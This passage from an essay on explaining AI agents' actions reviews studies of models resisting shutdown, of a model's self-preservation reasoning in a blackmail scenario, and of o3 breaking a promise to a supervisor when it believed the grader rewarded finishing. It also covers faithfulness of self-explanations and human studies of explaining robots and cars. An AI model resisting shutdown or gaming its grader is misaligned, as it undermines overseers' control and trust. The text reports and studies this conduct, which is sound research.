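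They then compared the model's decisions with and without the idea. Their measure is zero when the two sets of decisions have the same distribution. For self-preservation it was about 0.001 to 0.003, similar to the result of shifting a fifty-fifty choice by two to four percentage points. Sentences in which the model made a plan had a larger effect.

Macar and colleagues say that this doesn't settle whether self-preservation influences current models. One reason for caution is that the model can still read the e-mails about its replacement after we delete the sentence, just as the coffee agent can still read the price after we delete "kitchen coffee is free" from its reasoning. The experiment is good evidence that *stating* the motive had little effect. Testing whether the threat itself had an effect would require changing the e-mails.

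Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes an experiment that did change the situation. Other researchers had found that models sometimes avoided a shutdown that would have interrupted their work. The cause might have been a drive to survive, or instructions that left unclear whether finishing the work or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 runs, even when the prompt said that a newer model would replace it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, also found that behaviour depended on how clear the instruction was and where it appeared.

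One commenter objected that the model might still see that staying on would help it finish, but care more about obeying a clear order. That is a fair objection to the experiment with clearer instructions, but a further experiment avoids it by leaving the order unchanged and moving the shutdown to after the work was done. If the model had wanted to survive for its own sake, it would still have had a reason to resist, but it again complied in all 1,000 runs. This suggests that staying on had been a means to finishing the work, although a weak preference for survival could have gone unnoticed.

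### Making two goals recommend different acts

Two possible goals often lead to the same behaviour. The coffee agent might go to the kitchen because the user wants it to, or because it expects a high score from the *grader*, the program that scores it in training. If the user wants it to go to the kitchen and the grader also gives a high score for going there, we can't tell which goal it has by watching it. We need a case where the two goals lead to different actions, just as researchers had to separate the coin from the end of the level to test the CoinRun program.

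In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such cases by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and in the other's, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

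They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's behaviour depended much more on what it believed the grader would reward. Its written reasoning often made explicit that it was choosing on this basis, which shows that a stated motive can match the test result.

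The opposing preferences are essential. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs about only one party's preferences, and the models inferred what the other parties wanted. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style of code, inferred that the leadership wanted it too, and adopted it. Such a model would appear to care about European law if the documents didn't state the leadership's own preference.

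The researchers also checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trying to please. The researchers couldn't rule out that some difference between the documents, other than the stated preferences, made one party more persuasive. Their results apply only to the kinds of task they tested, mostly programming.

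### Whether models have inside knowledge

An explanation can be unfaithful in places and still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one answer helps to predict its next. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its judgment. Five other models then predict its judgment of a similar patient, with and without reading the explanation. The researchers measured

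(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If accuracy rose from 80% to 85%, the result would be 25%.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the results ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations helped. But for 5–15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, explaining that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

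*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that the size of the benefit also depends on which questions researchers use to test the predictions. Another approach is to ask a model what would have changed its answer. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to make the smallest edit to a text that would change their own answer, then checked whether the edit changed it. Larger models succeeded much more often, but the researchers recommend checking such explanations before relying on them.

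We might expect a model to explain itself better than an outsider could, and Mayne and colleagues found some support for this. They replaced each model's explanation of its own answer with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The original explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher on the study's measure.

Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage. They trained two models on the results of experiments like the one with "max" and "min", so that each learned to predict how edits to a prompt would change its own behaviour. They also trained each model on the same data about the other model, and it predicted the other model's behaviour as well as that model did itself.

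These results are compatible. In Mayne and colleagues' comparison, the outsider had explained its own answer, which it may have reached in a different way. Karvonen and colleagues' outsider had studied the model it was predicting. A model's explanation may therefore contain information that an outsider lacks at first but could learn by studying the model's behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues gave another model three tools that describe the first model's internal activity, and none improved these predictions either. The tools usually picked up both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but their descriptions almost never included a causal link between the two.

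### What reruns can't separate

An edit to a prompt may change more than one reason. If we write that kitchen coffee now costs as much as shop coffee, the agent may also infer that the user cares about money. Ward and colleagues' test with the explosive C-4 had the same weakness. Karvonen and colleagues discard experiments in which an edit changed several things at once. It also helps to test the same reason with several different edits. Renaming "max" and "min" as "a" and "b" prevented the mistake, but it made the names shorter as well as less suggestive. The long name "multiplier" also prevented the mistake, which suggests that the shorter length wasn't the cause.

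Edits to a chain of thought need similar care. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences, such as doubts about blackmail, the model often ignored them and the effect was close to zero. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects. So if a handwritten sentence changes nothing, the reason may be only that it didn't fit the chain of thought.

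Some reasons are hard to edit. We can delete a user's remark, but a model's suspicion that it is being tested may not correspond to any sentence we could delete. Højmark and colleagues' method of changing beliefs through training may help us find out whether such a suspicion made the model behave well, though it requires access to the model and far more work.

Reruns also show what an agent tends to do, but not why it acted as it did on a particular morning. In the invented example, the agent went to the kitchen in 90 runs with the user's remark and 40 without it. As many as 40 of the 90 trips might have happened without the remark, and the rates don't identify which ones.

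The hardest cases are those where either of two reasons is enough. Suppose the invented results had been these:

| Prompt | Trips to the kitchen in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 90 |
| Kitchen coffee costs as much as shop coffee | 88 |
| Kitchen coffee is free, but the user's remark is gone | 89 |
| Both changes | 15 |

If we removed only one reason at a time, we would conclude that neither mattered. Removing both shows that together they made a large difference. But the number of combinations to test doubles with each added reason. Ten possible reasons have 1,024 combinations, and at 100 runs each that is more than 100,000 runs.

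We can't tell even from the full table whether the agent acted on the price, the remark or both. Botterill raised the same difficulty for Davidson's argument about people. If the agent says that it went because the coffee was free, these results give us no grounds for calling that answer false, or for believing the agent if it adds that the user's remark had nothing to do with it.

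## What people ask for and what the answers do for them

A colleague who asks the coffee agent why it went to the kitchen probably expects the sort of answer a person would give, not a table of results from four hundred runs. Psychologists know a good deal about how people explain each other's actions, but much less about what people gain from such explanations when they come from a machine.

### Reasons, their background and what made the act possible

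Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, draw on Malle's theory of how people explain behaviour. Like Anscombe, Malle separates what people do on purpose from what merely happens to them. If Jo walks to the kitchen on purpose, people can explain it in three ways:

- by his *reasons*, meaning what he wanted and believed: he wanted coffee and thought Ann was out
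- by the *background of his reasons*, meaning whatever led him to want and believe these things: he had slept badly
- by *enabling factors*, meaning whatever made it possible for him to succeed: he had a staff card.

Malle calls the background the "causal history of reasons", which is a small part of what Lewis meant by a causal history. It differs from a reason because Jo need not have thought about his bad night when he set off for the kitchen. An enabling factor does not involve his motives, since the card would have worked just as well if he had been fetching the coffee for someone else.

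Malle and his colleagues found that people give reasons more often when explaining their own actions, and cite background factors more often when explaining other people's. So Jo is likely to say that he wanted coffee, while a colleague might say that Jo is always tired on Mondays.

None of the six factors in the coffee agent's full answer is background, which would require the agent to say something about its programmer. The agent's wish for kitchen coffee is a reason, but "its own card was there" is closer to an enabling factor. Winikoff says that conditions like this one explain why the agent was *able* to act, while Ann's absence and the agent's preferences explain why it *chose* as it did.

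### When people ask "how?" instead of "why?"

People become more interested in what made an action possible when the action looks difficult. McClure, Hilton and colleagues (2001), in *When people explain difficult actions, is the causal question how or why?*, asked participants which question they would use to find out more about an action that took substantial resources. They varied the difficulty by attributing the actions to rich people, poor people or a group they didn't describe. Participants asked "why?" more often and explained the actions more by goals when rich people did them, but asked "how?" more often and explained the actions more by what had made them possible when poor people did them.

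If a millionaire buys a yacht, we may wonder what she wants it for, but if a student with no savings buys one, we wonder where the money came from. We already know that yachts are nice to have. In a second study, McClure, Hilton and their co-authors found that an action's difficulty influenced which question people asked, and that the question predicted which explanation they preferred.

*Constraints on equifinality* (McClure, Densley and colleagues, 2001) adds that goals are good explanations only for outcomes the agent could control. "She wanted the money" explains why someone bought a lottery ticket, but not why she won.

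People don't always want to know an agent's goal, although most methods for explaining agents are based on the assumption that they do. They may want to know it on an ordinary morning. But suppose the coffee agent comes back from the kitchen with coffee on a day when every staff card is locked in a drawer. Its colleagues already know that it wanted coffee and would like to know how it got the machine to work.

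### Do people explain machines in the same way?

Maartje de Graaf and Malle argued in 2017, according to Miller, that people will expect artificial agents to explain themselves in the terms people use for one another, because people attribute human-like traits to those agents. De Graaf and Malle later analysed people's explanations of robots' behaviour. Thellman and de Graaf cite that analysis as evidence that people spontaneously use the same tools to explain robots as they do to explain humans.

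This is evidence about how people talk. Someone can say that the coffee machine "wants" a card without believing that it wants anything. Datteri (2025) points out in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* that few experiments on human-robot interaction have set out to study whether people believe that robots have minds.

But the words people choose can correlate with how they treat a robot. Thellman and de Graaf describe an experiment in which 155 people watched a video of someone trying to trick a humanoid robot called Pepper. While the robot was looking away, the person moved a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one. Nineteen percent of the viewers explained the robot's behaviour by saying that it believed the person was deceiving it. These viewers were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation.

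Thellman and de Graaf think that robots mostly have beliefs about things like balls and cups, not about what people are trying to make them believe. If so, these viewers gave the robot a reason it couldn't have had. A robot that explained itself in everyday language might encourage this mistake, unless the explanation also made clear what the robot doesn't take into account.

### Explaining a car that stops for pedestrians

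Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*. They made short animated videos of 14 traffic scenes, viewed from above, with one car in blue. They showed seven scenes to each of 54 people, told them where the blue car was going, and asked them to write a plain description of what it did and three kinds of explanation. The table gives the best-rated examples for a scene in which the car turns right and stops at a crossing.

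| What the researchers asked for | Example, in short | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Why the car took these actions "over different actions to reach its goal" | To obey the law and keep the pedestrians safe | 4.8 |
| How the scene influenced the car | Two pedestrians were waiting, and the turn was sharp | 4.78 |
| What changes would make the car act differently | With no pedestrians, it could have sped up at once | 4.33 |

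Another 382 people each rated 13 explanations of a single scene. On average, they gave higher ratings to answers about purposes and influences than to answers about what would have changed the car's behaviour. This difference was small compared with the differences between good and bad answers to the same request. For example, "It just followed the directions" answered the question about purpose for the scene in the table, but scored only 2.06.

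Answers to the request about purposes scored no higher than answers to the request about influences, but other results suggest that people like to hear about purposes. People rated an explanation higher the more it seemed to be about the car's goals, desires or intentions, whichever request it answered. Even when the researchers asked only for a description, 38% of the answers contained phrases such as "in order to" or "waited to".

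Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people may like to hear about purposes because these still apply when circumstances change. For example, a driver still wants to get home when the usual road is closed.

The low ratings for the third kind of answer are surprising because earlier experiments found the opposite. Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne showed people a program's decisions about whether a driver was over the alcohol limit. People were more satisfied with "if the person had drunk 3 units, they would be below the limit" than with "drinking 5 units caused the person to be above the limit". Gyevnar and colleagues think the results differ because this program applies a simple rule, whereas people see a car in traffic as an agent with aims.

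They also distinguish two kinds of counterfactual. "If the pedestrians had not been crossing, the car would not have stopped" changes the cause. "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians" changes the action, and so gives a reason for stopping. The researchers had asked for the first kind, so their result isn't evidence against the second.

Another problem with the comparison is that the request about purposes included the words "over different actions", which makes it a contrastive question as well. If people had clearly preferred its answers, we couldn't have told whether they liked the purpose or the contrast.

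Half the writers read that the blue car was self-driving, and the other half read only that it was a car. The two groups' explanations didn't detectably differ in how much they seemed to be about goals or in how highly others rated them. So people appear to write about self-driving cars much as they write about cars with drivers. But raters were always asked how good an explanation was for a self-driving car, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would accept the same explanation more readily from a human driver.

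### Working out which contrast the asker has in mind

When people ask in conversation why something happened, they rarely state the foil, the alternative they are contrasting it with. Hilton (1991), in *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation*, stresses that explanations depend on contrast cases and on the constraints of conversation. An explainer has to guess the foil, and could do so in at least three ways: by considering what people would have expected beforehand, what most resembles what happened, or what now seems like it could have happened instead.

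In *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’*, Besch and Gerstenberg compared possible meanings of a "why" question, using 200 participants and 15 very short stories. In one story, only Frank wants cooler air, the air outside is hotter than the air inside, and the air conditioning works better than the window. Sally opens the window, and someone asks why. They might be wondering why Sally did it and not Frank, why she opened the window instead of leaving it shut, or why she didn't turn on the air conditioning.

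About fifty people chose the question they thought the asker meant. Three other groups of about fifty never saw that question. One group said what could happen next, before learning what Sally did. The second said which alternative was closest to what she did, and the third said what could have happened instead. The researchers checked how well each group's answers predicted the foils in the chosen questions.

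| What the group judged | Correlation with the chosen foils | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| What could happen next | 0.58 | 33% |
| What is closest to what happened | 0.62 | 37% |
| What could have happened instead | 0.82 | 67% |

Sally opening the window shows how an event can change the likely foil. Before she acts, Frank seems the obvious person to do something, since he is the one who is hot. Once she has opened the window, we may suppose that she was hot too, or wanted to do Frank a favour. We are then puzzled about why she opened the window instead of using the air conditioning, which would have worked better.

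Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that people choose a foil by working out what the asker found surprising. I think their evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests. "What could have happened instead?" is almost a request for a foil, so it is not very surprising that the answers match. The researchers also told participants to assume that the asker knew everything they knew. In real conversations the asker often knows less, or knows different things. When a colleague who saw Ann at her desk at nine asks why the agent went to the kitchen, he is probably thinking of her pod machine. An agent that considered only its own knowledge that Ann was out would probably think he meant the shop.

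Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four language models, which had to reply with a single letter. Llama 3.1 70B's most common choice matched people's in 12 of the 15 stories, compared with 10 for GPT-5.2, 6 for Mistral 7B and 5 for Qwen2.5 7B. Guessing would match about 5. Newer models, or models that could reason before replying, might do better. For now, the researchers suggest that people state the foil when they ask a chatbot "why?".

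### A test of contrastive answers

If contrastive answers are shorter and closer to what people want to know, people should prefer them. Winikoff tested this with 161 people recruited online. Each read three scenarios about a robot that makes pancakes and three about search-and-rescue drones. After learning what the system did, one group got a full explanation, another got a contrastive one, and a third got none.

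He excluded 30 people who had missed at least one of two questions designed to catch inattentive readers. He excluded another 27 because their answers to a short question about trust disagreed too much with their answers to a longer set of questions. That left 104, or about 35 in each group. The second exclusion is a little worrying because it depends on people's answers about trust, which the experiment was meant to measure. If one kind of explanation left people unsure how far to trust the system, more of the people who saw it could have been excluded.

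At the end, people in all three groups compared the full and contrastive explanations for every scenario.

| What the system did | Contrastive explanation, in short | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| The robot took ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients were at home | Contrastive |
| The robot mixed the ingredients by hand | It had no mixer | Contrastive |
| The robot flipped a pancake with a spatula | It had a spatula | Full |
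| A drone with a low battery flew towards a charging station | It was not at the charging station | Full |
| A drone gave supplies to a rescuer | It was with the rescuer and had supplies to deliver | No clear preference |
| A drone flew towards the depot | It had no supplies and was not at the depot | No clear preference |

Winikoff suggests that people disliked the answer about the spatula because it used the wrong foil. The program had compared flipping the pancake with a spatula to tossing it in the air. Someone who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake *now* would want to hear that the first side was ready, and only the full explanation included this.

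The same problem seems to affect the charging station example. The drone had agreed to guide a rescuer, so the obvious question is why it flew to the charging station instead. It did so because its battery was low. But the program used "charging the battery" as the foil, so it explained why the drone wasn't charging yet. In both cases, people were judging an explanation that didn't answer their question.

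People who read contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people who read full ones did. On a five-point scale, the median was 3.5 against 3.0 for the pancake robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drones. They were also more confident that the robot had done the right thing in the first two scenarios. But they didn't rate the explanations as better, or as closer to the right level of detail.

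They felt they understood the system better in only one of the six scenarios (p = 0.04). If the explanations made no difference and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would still be about one in four. This is weak evidence that contrastive explanations improved anyone's understanding.

The wording of the full explanations may account for some of the lost trust. In the last two scenarios, the drone had agreed to deliver supplies, but the full explanation said that it had "a task to guide the first responder". The contrastive explanations didn't mention this task. Readers who noticed the mismatch had a good reason to trust the drone less, regardless of how long the explanation was or whether it used a contrast.

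### No explanation at all

Winikoff expected both kinds of explanation to increase trust compared with giving none. Neither did so to a statistically significant extent. For both systems, people who had read no explanation had a slightly *higher* median than those who had read a full one, though this could easily be chance. (Winikoff reports the medians for full explanations differently in two places, apparently because he swapped the two systems.)

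In the spatula and charging station scenarios, people who read full explanations were significantly less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read no explanation. Yet these were the two scenarios where people preferred full explanations to contrastive ones. So people's preferences may not predict how an explanation will affect their confidence.

Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off. He cites a study by Frank Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations, possibly because the explanations told them things they already knew. A simpler possibility is that explaining an action that already seems sensible raises doubts about it. Someone given four reasons why a robot used a spatula to flip a pancake may start to wonder whether there was anything to explain.

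### Trust, understanding and truth

More trust is good only if the system deserves it. In all six of Winikoff's scenarios, the system did something reasonable, so trusting it more made people's judgments more accurate. The experiment didn't test whether a contrastive explanation would also make people trust a robot that was about to make a mistake. To find out, researchers would have to include some mistakes and see whether the explanations helped people notice them.

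"Trust" also meant different things in the two experiments. Winikoff asked people how far they agreed with "I trust the autonomous system". Gyevnar and colleagues asked whether an explanation helped people judge when they should and should not trust the car, and found that the kind of explanation made very little difference. Someone who learns that a car can't see pedestrians in fog might strongly agree that the explanation helped them judge this, but disagree that they trust the car.

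Trust also doesn't have to rise or fall with understanding. In the StarCraft experiment by Madumal and colleagues, causal explanations helped people predict what the agent would do but didn't significantly increase their trust in it. Winikoff's contrastive explanations increased trust but showed little sign of improving understanding, which he measured only by asking people whether they thought they understood. Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that explanations people find satisfying may not help them predict what a car will do.

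An explanation can also be useful for purposes other than prediction or trust, such as deciding who is accountable. According to Winikoff, Daniel Omeiza and colleagues found that contrastive explanations of self-driving cars did not improve people's understanding compared with plain answers to "why?", but did make people significantly better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss. This makes sense, because to blame a driver we usually need to know what else the driver could have done.

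Explanations can also mislead people about who is accountable. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that after an accident, a company could describe its car's behaviour in human terms and so draw attention away from the people who designed it. "The car wanted to avoid the pedestrian" might satisfy people because it shifts attention in this way.

None of these ratings measures whether an explanation is true. The blue car that stopped at the crossing was an animation, with no driver or program weighing the pedestrians' safety, so the best-rated explanation described a decision that the car never made. A program did produce Winikoff's explanations, by reading them from a tree of goals. But if someone had drawn the wrong tree for the pancake robot, his participants could not have known.
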